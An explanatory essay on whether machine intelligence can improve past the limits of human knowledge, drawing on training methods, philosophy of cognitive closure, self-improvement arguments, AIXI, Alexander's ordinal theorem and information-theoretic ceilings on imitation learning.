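# Can machine intelligence bootstrap past the limits of human knowledge, and are there shortcuts?

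## What does it mean to bootstrap past the human ceiling?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to match people at many kinds of mental work largely by learning from what people had written. Bootstrapping past the human ceiling would mean that a system kept improving by building on its own outputs, with no more capable teacher to copy. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible and, if so, how fast it could happen. Critics of AI once called the hope that a machine could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy".

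A student can learn a century of physics in a few years because other people have already made the mistakes, run the experiments and written up what worked. The student can't learn the next century's physics this way, because no book contains it yet. Thomas Wolf writes in *The Einstein AI model* that he was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but became a mediocre doctoral researcher who couldn't invent anything beyond minor variations on known theory. Writing in 2025, he thought language models were the same kind of student, and remarked that they had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

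That remark now looks outdated. By December 2026, AI systems had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers, in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists these results among others and adds that today's models remain weak at continual learning and robust planning. Much of the dispute is about whether such results are the work of a researcher or of an extremely good student.

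### How developers train current models

A language model is a neural network: a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Developers begin with pretraining. They run a huge body of mostly human-made text through the network and adjust the parameters so that the words which really came next get a higher probability. Write $Q$ for the distribution the text comes from and $P$ for the model's own. Pretraining looks for the $P$ that minimises

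$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[-\log P(X)] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

which is the model's average surprise at real text. The entropy $H(Q)$ depends on the text alone. The other term measures how far $P$ is from $Q$; it cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when $P = Q$. So the best possible outcome of pretraining, by its own measure, is a perfect imitator of its source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out this line of thought in order to dispute it, since it seems to imply that a model which learns from human data cannot surpass human intelligence. One gap is visible already. $Q$ is the writing of everybody at once, and no single person knows that much.

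The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. The source of the scores matters a lot. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from human preferences between answers, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits this method with getting language models to follow instructions. Developers now also use verifiers, which are anything that can check whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game, a suite of software tests, or an experiment. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can therefore generate many mathematics problems and keep only the ones that check out, and developers can train the next model on those. Training material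 that comes from a model or a simulator instead of from people is called synthetic data.

The balance between the two kinds of training has shifted quickly. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning had grown to more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data company that serves several large developers. Chetan Rane, one of the company's heads of product, said the share had probably been less than a quarter six months earlier. Genewein and colleagues report a similar shift in computing power, with the later stages of training starting to use more than pretraining. Rane also warned that what a model learns through reinforcement learning carries over only partly to new situations.

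Developers also let models think for longer when in use. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, already near the estimated level of human experts. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out in a session is lost unless someone stores it. But developers can train a later model on answers that an earlier one reached through long reasoning. The later model then starts where the earlier one finished, which is the simplest form of bootstrapping in practice.

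### Human level and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "human level" suggests. A superintelligence outperforms the best humans, or large organisations of them, across nearly all cognitive work. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is not a superintelligence because it only plays Go.

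Genewein and colleagues illustrate their version of the upper bar with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years using 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The scenario is limited to 2010 technology because experts with later technology might build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem.

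Both definitions rest on a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Human ability is one point on this scale, and nothing in the score's definition makes it an upper limit. The score is incomputable, so nobody can calculate a given system's exact position on the scale.

A system could go from the level of the median person to that of a good specialist in every field at once without discovering anything, because people already know all of that material or have written it down. No person has ever done this, and it would be enormously useful. The hard question about bootstrapping is whether a system can go beyond that level.

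### Three ceilings

The phrase "human ceiling" runs together three separate limits: what people know, what they can conceive of, and what they can check.

What people know changes every year. In 1940 nobody knew the structure of DNA, though chemists knew that molecules have structures and had some idea what evidence for one would look like. A system gets past the limit of what people know whenever it discovers something true that no person had found, and AI systems now do this regularly in mathematics.

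People's existing concepts limit what they can conceive of. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine an AI system that learned to reason from the human thought of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by animism, a thousand years ago in theistic terms, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. More text from the same period would not have helped much. Wolf argues that even "move 37", which startled expert players in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, was a straight-A student's answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, and that the conceptual breakthrough would have been to invent Go.

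Human checking can also impose a ceiling. If experts score a model's proposals before anyone has tried them out, the model cannot learn to prefer a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton call this ceiling impenetrable. A good verifier lifts it, but there isn't one yet for general ability. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem to build a finite, usable test that still measures general intelligence once there are no human answers to compare with.

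A result can exceed one of these limits without exceeding the others. A computer-checked proof of an old conjecture adds to what people know, but it may use only concepts they already had, and they can trust the checker even if they cannot follow the proof. By contrast, anyone can understand the claim that some drug adds ten years to a human life, but confirming it might take decades.

### More thinking and better thinking

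A machine could also exceed people either by doing more of the same kind of thinking or by thinking better. Most of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds are of the first kind. Computers can run a program faster and copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience in a way that people cannot.

A large enough number of human-level systems may count as exceeding the human ceiling. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that the collective would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single system were a genius. The objection is that greater numbers help only with problems that can be divided into parts or solved by longer search. Even in chess, longer search fails without better judgement, and strong programs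 depend on knowing which lines to ignore. Human organisations also draw much of their strength from members who know different things, and it is unclear how far near-identical copies would share that benefit. More copies also would not speed up physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

### The argument that there is no shortcut

In this debate, a shortcut is a way to gain knowledge or ability without repeating the slow process of conjecture and testing by which people gained theirs. The strongest case against shortcuts draws on several authors.

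1. Machines reached human level by absorbing knowledge that people had already gained.
2. Above that level there is nothing left to absorb.
3. New knowledge requires new concepts, and tests to sort the good ones from the bad.
4. Machines face both tasks on the same terms as people.
5. Therefore, past human level, progress slows to the pace of science.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the recent jump in AI to billions of readily available documents, the product of millennia of observation, testing and refinement by billions of people. Models have now been trained on most of that material, so further training on it should bring diminishing returns, and getting meaningful new data takes physical effort as well as computation. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

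Genewein and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate the need for concepts and tests. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today, but the text contained only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the same case using Archimedes. If prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, it places Archimedes at roughly 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes was perhaps as clever as Einstein, but he had no chance of reaching relativity from where he stood. The paper argues that a superintelligence without the evidence likewise could not deduce quantum field theory from classical mechanics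 by reasoning alone. The step numbers are only illustrative, and the thought experiment rests on intuition, since Genewein and colleagues did not build the model.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, states this conclusion bluntly, predicting that limits will set in once AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Genewein and colleagues write more carefully that if machines have to form new concepts from raw observation and then confirm them against the physical world, the growth of intelligence might be tied to the pace of empirical science instead of the growth of computing power. They leave open whether this will happen.

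The argument depends mostly on the claim that machines face the work "on the same terms as people". This could mean that a machine needs evidence about the world just as a person does, which is hard to deny. It could also mean that a machine needs as much evidence, and as much time to decide what to do with it, but that doesn't follow from the first reading. The "pace of science" also varies with how many researchers there are and how quickly they think, and copying and faster hardware would change both. The argument is much weaker in mathematics, where a test can be a computation, than in medicine.

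The early steps of the argument leave room for different conclusions. Silver and Sutton agree that human data is running out, that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond it, and that progress takes hypotheses and experiments. From this they conclude that AI should get its own experience by acting in the world, and they expect superhuman abilities to follow.

### Where a shortcut might lie

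Four candidates come up repeatedly, and each would break the argument at a different place.

The most modest version is removing human error. If different people make different mistakes, a system that learns from all of them might end up more accurate than any of its teachers. It would then rise somewhat above human level before it ran out of human knowledge to absorb. This can work only for mistakes that vary from person to person, because an error shared by a whole civilisation, like the animism in Silver and Sutton's example, looks just like knowledge in the data.

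Machines may also have more to learn from human records, which could hold regularities that nobody has noticed because no person can read more than a small fraction of them. Even *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* allows that neural networks may find knowledge people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers, if the data is good and has real structure. How much a machine can find this way depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given amount of data.

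A system can also teach itself with the help of a verifier, as game-playing programs have done through self-play. It can then practice as much as its computing budget allows, and human knowledge sets no obvious limit. This may not work in every field, since a proof checker can verify mathematics but nothing comparable exists for history or biology. Simulators might fill part of the gap, but in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

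The most ambitious candidate is to automate AI research itself. Machines would design better learners, which might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress. This would weaken the claim of equal terms, because the machines would still need evidence but would keep getting better at using it. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects this route to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Many AI research experiments run on computers and need no laboratory, which helps. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even a purely digital researcher has to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times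 stronger just to sustain itself.

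## Is there a limit to human understanding, and would a machine share it?

Of the three human ceilings, the limit on what people can conceive of is the hardest to locate, because nobody can give an example of an idea that nobody can have. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether it exists. A machine might get past such a limit if it came from the human brain in particular, but not if it came from the nature of thinking.

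### The case for a limit

A dog can't be taught to understand prime numbers, and the linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that some things are likewise beyond human understanding. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he separated problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has solved them yet, from mysteries, which will always elude them. In *The end of science?*, a critique of this school of thought, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) trace Chomsky's view to his idea of a "science-forming faculty", the set of mental abilities that people bring to inquiry. In his account, the structure of this faculty limits which theories people can reach.

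Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, argued that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism, but his argument for a limit on thought covers any finite thinking system. Such a system has some built-in structure, which constrains the representations it can process, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent. The argument also applies to machines, since a computer program is a finite system with a structure, but it gives no reason to expect a machine's bounds to match human ones.

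The argument is weakest where it infers a limit on understanding from the mind's fixed structure. An adding machine and a general-purpose computer both have fixed structures, but the adding machine can do very little, while the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Boudry and colleagues suggest that human thought, extended by language and mathematics, may be more like the computer. Deferring to experts and instruments also lets people pick up concepts they could not have formed alone. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still have beliefs about elms, because other people can tell them apart.

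McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea copies a sense impression, as David Hume thought human ideas did. This mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might still notice the behaviour of matter that atoms explain, but it would never understand why matter behaves that way.

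McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience. People can't find this property by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. They can't find it by examining the brain either, because that reveals only matter arranged in space, and McGinn thinks nothing of that sort could explain experience. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would cover what bats experience when they navigate by echo. Anyone who understood the theory would have to grasp what those experiences are like. People can't do that, so it seems they can't understand the theory.

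McGinn treats closure as relative to a type of mind. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and a machine that formed concepts differently from us might be able to grasp P. His paper also mentions John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that human ideas depend so closely on perception that the true science of matter would always be out of reach. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong about this, which is awkward for McGinn because Locke's reasons were much like his own.

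### Having a theory without grasping it

Locke may have been half right. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of matter, but many of them find it impossible to picture what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, base their reply to McGinn on this difference between having a theory and grasping it intuitively. People are representationally closed to some part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even with it in front of them.

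People can describe something correctly without being able to picture it. Mathematicians can count the edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube, and work out its symmetries, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence for closure is really a report of feeling baffled and finding no explanation plausible. That suggests people would find the true theory of consciousness hard to grasp, but not that they could never find it, write it down and test it. The bat argument is harder to dismiss in this way because it concerns which concepts people can form, not how puzzled they feel. Still, a person born blind can learn much of the science of colour vision, and it is debatable how much of the theory that person would miss.

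Vlerick and Boudry admit that they have only defeated an argument, not shown that the human mind can understand everything. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends the closure thesis against another of McGinn's critics, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel.

A second reply is that the pessimists are asking about a single brain without equipment. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but instruments convert both into something people can perceive. Writing extends memory, and computer models let scientists study a climate too complex to work through in their heads. Collaboration helps too. Boudry and colleagues think probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, although the scientific community does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this distributed comprehension.

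Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might conclude that humans would never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. Human biology has changed little since then, yet satellite navigation now depends on the theory of curved space-time. Anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery would therefore have to show that no combination of tools, notations and collaborators could help, including those that nobody has invented yet.

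Dennett makes a related objection, that whoever frames a supposedly unanswerable question has already begun the investigation that might answer it. McGinn can reply that his imaginary Humean mind recognises a problem it cannot solve. He has a weaker reply to the example of the aliens, whose argument used the same kind of evidence as his, about the same species, and reached the wrong conclusion.

If computers count as tools that extend human understanding, so do AI systems. A theory that only a machine could find and follow would then be within human reach, as long as people could use it. This definition makes the limit of human understanding very hard to reach, but partly because it credits people with what the machine does. It also changes what people would notice as machines improved, which might be that they had more and more true theories that no person understands.

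Boudry and colleagues expect that if science has a limit, reaching it will feel like sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall. Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, wrote that each advance makes the next task harder and demands more of researchers. The difference matters for machines because extra labour and speed would not get research past a wall, but they do carry it further through a swamp, even though each step takes more work than the last.

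### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person with enough time and memory could come to understand anything that any mind can explain. The idea is modeled on the universal computer. Once a computer has a small set of basic operations, adding more may make it faster but won't let it solve any problem it couldn't already solve in principle. If explanation works the same way, a machine's mind could surpass a person's only in speed and memory, and people can make up some of that difference with notes and computers.

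DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer, opened a forum debate on a version of this claim. One participant asked whether it holds for a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If universality is all or nothing, some people must fall just short of it, and somebody should be able to say roughly where the line is. If it comes in degrees, some mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Being a universal computer also isn't enough, because an ant's brain might qualify as one if it had unlimited memory, and ants can't explain anything. A defender replied that universal learning is a property of the software, not the neurons. That may be true, but nobody has specified the software well enough to test whether people run it.

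A limit of this kind would also be hard to notice for anyone who had it. One participant compared it with number systems. Ordinary numerals can express any whole number, so someone who knew only whole numbers might well call the numerals universal. That person would have no way to write a half and wouldn't know that anything was missing.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, they may not have enough time to do it. A person with a pencil could in principle work out a language model's next word by hand. If the network uses all of its 100 billion parameters for each word, this would take at least 100 billion multiplications, or more than 3,000 years at one per second. Even then, the person would not know why that word was the right one, because carrying out a procedure is different from explaining something. A problem that takes 10,000 years of one person's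 concentrated thought may also be explicable in principle, but nobody will explain it unless the work can be shared.

Even a machine limited to thoughts a person could have might think them much faster. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumed that computers would keep improving at their historical rate, so that a human-level program would run a thousand times faster ten years after its arrival. By Hall's calculation, it could then take a college course in ten minutes, including the homework, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

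Universality therefore puts no practical limit on how far machines could get ahead of people. It does rule out a machine having an idea that people could never learn, however much time and help they had. It would also mean that a machine that reached universality would face no limit in principle, either at human level or above it. A few centuries of scientific success fit this claim well, which is part of its appeal, but they are also what one would expect if there were a limit that science had not yet reached.

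### The bootstrap fallacy

The phrase "bootstrap fallacy" comes from decades of disappointment with learning programs. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that sixty programmers might write a mind directly in fifty years, if they wasted nothing. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and educate it. Researchers tried many versions of this, and each one stalled. Hall asks whether the failures reflect those particular machines or all possible ones. He uses "universality" for the ability to improve oneself without limit, which is stronger than the ability to understand anything that another mind can explain. People might be able to build a machine as clever as themselves, and that machine might be able to do the same, without either being able to exceed that level.

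The first argument against such a machine is that no known mind has set off a runaway improvement in its own intelligence. Animals learn only within narrow limits. Children learn quickly, but in phases, such as language acquisition, that end by adulthood, when the mind is fairly stable. This is a fair description of brains, but it is weak evidence about software, because people can't rewrite or copy their brains.

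The argument from experience rests mainly on two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts by combining ones it already had, and Eurisko also tried to discover better rules for guiding the search. Hall thinks they came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. Both started well and then stalled, because the number of combinations grew faster than the programs could search them. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a simpler case of the same pattern. A program that optimises other programs can optimise itself, but this makes it faster without making it better at finding improvements. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

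This evidence is now partly out of date. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI when Hall wrote, and he predicted that early human-level systems would work as secretaries and truck drivers before they worked as programmers. AI systems now translate whole programs from one language into another, so a long record of failure did not reliably predict progress in programming. It may not predict progress in self-improvement either, though today's systems still depend on people to supply their hardware and decide how to train them, and no system has yet improved itself without limit.

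A more theoretical argument for a limit comes from inductive bias. Any finite set of observations fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its preference for some of those rules over others. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will probably guess that 32 comes next. But if the numbers are the most regions a circle can be divided into by joining one, two, three, four and five points on its edge, the next is 31. A strong bias lets a learner generalise from a few examples but misleads it when the bias doesn't match the world, while a weak bias leaves it too many possibilities to search. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

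Hall answers that a community can overcome this even if an individual can't. People have different biases, many of which are wrong. Alfred Wegener was in a small minority when he argued that the continents move, but other geologists eventually accepted the idea. A community can try many biases and keep those that fit some part of reality. This works only if its members really differ and evidence can settle their disputes. A million copies of one AI system would share a bias and could all get stuck at the same point.

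Hall's positive case includes several arguments by analogy. No factory can build a copy of itself, and without the example of living cells, people might have concluded that self-reproduction was impossible. Evolution also searches through combinations and builds on what it finds, so if it had the same limits as AM, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Its continued progress suggests that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. Evolution shows that open-ended improvement is possible, but it took billions of years, so it is hardly a shortcut. Hall also appeals to the feeling many people have that they could learn anything with enough time. He notes the obvious reply that people would not be aware of whatever they can't be aware of.

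Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. A scientist learns slowly, forgets, grows old and dies. The scientific community has none of these problems, and it eventually replaces theories that restrict what it can see. There seems to be no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so human level would be enough for unlimited improvement. Hall guesses that each machine would have to be at the level of a research scientist, and that the average person may be just below it. He expects this requirement to slow any takeoff.

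Much of this is persuasive, but the lack of a visible upper bound is weak evidence that there is none. Science has grown partly by employing more people and buying more expensive instruments, which we would also expect if research were getting harder, as in Planck's swamp. A community of machines would still have to test its theories.

### Limits on every mind

Some limits don't depend on how a mind works. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds that would apply to a superintelligence. The last column of the table below compares each limit with where people are now.

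| Kind of limit | What it rules out | How close people are to it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light; computation beyond a certain speed or density | Very far: nerve signals are millions of times slower than light |
| Real time | Learning the result of an experiment early, if no simulation is good enough | Already there, in much of biology and the social sciences |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly or without energy; some arrangements of matter altogether | Varies; better methods can still save time and energy |
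| Ignorance | Predictions more precise than the measurements allow | Close, wherever people already make good use of their data |
| Complexity | Fast exact solutions to the hardest cases of some problems | Varies; approximations often work well |
| Logic | A method that settles every mathematical question | The limit is not at any particular level of ability |

The limits people have already reached are on access to the world, not on understanding. They would hold back a machine too. How much reasoning can make up for missing experiments is a separate question. The table is less helpful on specific goals. For example, Genewein and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

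The limits of logic are the best known and the easiest to misuse. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses the first to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is impossible, so the first program can't exist. Kurt Gödel had already proved a related result about mathematics, that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers does not follow from the axioms.

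Neither theorem is about human-level intelligence. Mathematicians can add an unprovable statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will then have other statements it can't prove. Gödel's theorem would apply to both a weak theorem-prover and a superintelligence, and it doesn't limit how much more capable the superintelligence could be. Yampolskiy cites one attempt to be more specific, by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who places human-level intelligence no higher than a class of problems called $\Sigma_2$. But this class includes everything that any computer can solve and also problems that no computer can, so the bound is far above any actual machine or person.

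Whether the theorems apply to people depends on whether a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Most scientists assume it could. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce. Some philosophers argue that people escape Gödel's theorem because they can see that the unprovable statement is true. To see this, though, they have to know the axioms are consistent, and a machine that knew this could draw the same conclusion.

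Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. That work can grow so quickly that no machine, however clever, has a practical way to solve the worst cases exactly. Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance that people are already close to. Computers have solved checkers, so no future intelligence will play it better than the best programs already do. A superintelligence would do no better at noughts and crosses than a careful child. These ceilings differ from task to task, and there is no reason to expect them all to be at human level.

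### The best possible learner

The Legg–Hutter score does have a theoretical maximum. In symbols, the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over environments that a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so simpler environments count for more.

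AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives those with shorter programs a higher starting probability. Ray Solomonoff devised this way of making predictions, and Hall cites it in favour of universality because it can detect any regularity that a computer could generate. As observations come in, AIXI raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across the remaining hypotheses. It explores only when the information looks worth having. No agent can beat AIXI on the weighted average, though another agent might beat it in a particular environment.

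If the world is computable, AIXI is a limit on both people and machines, but nobody knows how far below it people are. No computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, although for the crude versions each equal improvement takes a rapidly growing amount. They also suggest that pretraining can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. If so, the theory gives no reason for current methods to stop at human level. They consider these arguments incomplete and add that the methods may still turn out to have practical flaws.

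On average across computable environments, Solomonoff's method makes the fewest mistakes any predictor could, so it marks the limit of sample efficiency. But even a perfect reasoner like AIXI can't use a shortcut to avoid gathering evidence, because it doesn't know at first which world it is in and has to act and observe to find out. The theory doesn't provide an estimate of how much less evidence it would need than a human scientist, which is the practical question.

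AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself. The original theory therefore explains little about a machine that studies and redesigns itself. Recent work extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

### Machines that design their successors

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, finds that under certain assumptions, a machine that designs another machine must be more intelligent than the one it designs. This would make bootstrapping impossible for a lone machine, so the assumptions are worth examining closely.

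Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and eventually $\omega\cdot 2$ and $\omega^2$. Every ordinal has a larger one, but any sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing must end after finitely many steps.

Some computer programs can serve as notations for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. One that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints all of these in turn, for ever, stands for $\omega$. In general, a program $p$ is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and its ordinal $|p|$ is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. To write notations for much larger ordinals, an agent has to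 notice a pattern in the previous notations and find a way to jump past all of them at once, which Alexander thinks takes creativity and an ability to generalise. The intelligence $|X|$ of an agent $X$ is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which $X$ knows a notation.

Now suppose that agent X creates agent Y. X knows Y's code, and also knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The theorem states that $|X| > |Y|$. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives a short version of the proof:

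1. Because X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every notation Y would list if Y spent eternity listing them. X doesn't need to run P.
2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
3. So X knows that P is itself a notation. Its ordinal is the smallest one above everything on Y's list, which is exactly $|Y|$.
4. X's intelligence is greater than the ordinal of any notation X knows. Therefore $|X| > |P| = |Y|$.

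If Y creates a third agent under the same conditions, intelligence falls again. Descending sequences of ordinals must end, so the line of descendants must end too, though it can be extremely long. For example, an agent at $\omega$ could have a successor at one million, followed by a million more generations.

The result compares a designer with its creation at any level of intelligence, so it sets no limit near human level. It would apply equally to idealised human designers. Alexander also points out that the proof fails if two machines collaborate, each writing half of a successor and keeping that half secret, because neither then knows the whole code. He compares this with the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can reproduce for ever without an occasional second parent.

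Real designers can avoid the theorem more simply, because they don't know that their successors are truthful. The developers of a language model know its code in the relevant sense, since they can inspect every parameter. But they can't prove that every mathematical statement it would make is true, and current models do make false ones. Developers instead test the model on examples and release it if it does well enough. Step 2 of the proof then fails, and nothing prevents the successor from ranking above its designers. The same would be true of a machine that designed its successor by training and testing, unless it required a proof that the successor was truthful.

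The measure also leaves out most of what people mean by progress. Alexander's agents know every fact they would list if they spent eternity listing facts, and their knowledge includes everything that follows logically from what they know. He accepts that Y might be much faster than X and better at solving problems. On his measure, the AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture added nothing, because the conjecture follows from Lean's axioms and an idealised agent that accepted them would already have known it was true.

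## Can a system trained on human work become better than the humans?

A model that imitated human writing perfectly would also copy its errors. If a third of people get a question wrong, the model would get it wrong a third of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on training language models, argues that a model that imitates people perfectly will match them but not surpass them. More examples from the same people would not help, because their ability is the limit.

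In an idealised case this is a theorem. Suppose that $k$ experts answer questions, that chance decides which expert answers each one, and that a model $\hat f$ learns the resulting mixture of answers perfectly. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$, then the model's score is

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't be larger than the largest number that goes into it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this and then look for ways around it. They say that a model "transcends" its experts if it scores higher than the best of them. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts did. Real training data break the first assumption, and developers can easily drop the second.

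### What processing can add

A more general argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. Let $X$ be whatever we want to know about the world, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained model. The mutual information $I(X;D)$ measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about $X$. If the model's only source on $X$ is the data, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

By the data-processing inequality, a model $Z$ trained on data $D$ can't contain more information about $X$ than the data does, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $I(X;D)$. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives a short proof. All of the model's information about $X$ came from the data, so someone who already has the data learns nothing more about $X$ from the model. The information about $X$ in the data and the model together is therefore exactly $I(X;D)$, and the model alone can't contain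 more than the two together.

Processing data adds no information about the world. A machine that had only a library from 1900 could not work out who won the 1950 football World Cup, however long it thought. A model also cannot learn more about the world by training only on its own outputs, unless something from outside, such as a verifier, helps to select them.

But the limit is the information in the data, which may be far more than the people who wrote it understood. The inequality also counts everything that follows from the data as already known, much as Alexander's idealised agents know every consequence of what they know. The product of two large primes determines the primes, so by this measure someone who has the product gains nothing from learning them, even though finding them could take longer than anyone has.

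*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computing power, and uses DeepMind's AlphaZero to show why one is needed. AlphaZero was given only the rules of board games and learned by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them, yet it plays better than any person.

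The same paper discusses the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would need nothing else. A weaker observer does better by noticing that certain patterns travel across the grid and learning how they interact. That observer has learned something that follows from the rules but isn't stated in them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the general point that processing can bring out structure that a limited observer could not otherwise use.

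So the inequality rules out learning facts that the data leave open, but not drawing conclusions that everyone has missed. It restricts very little in mathematics, where the axioms already imply every theorem that anyone will prove from them. It is a much tighter limit on a question such as whether a new drug is safe.

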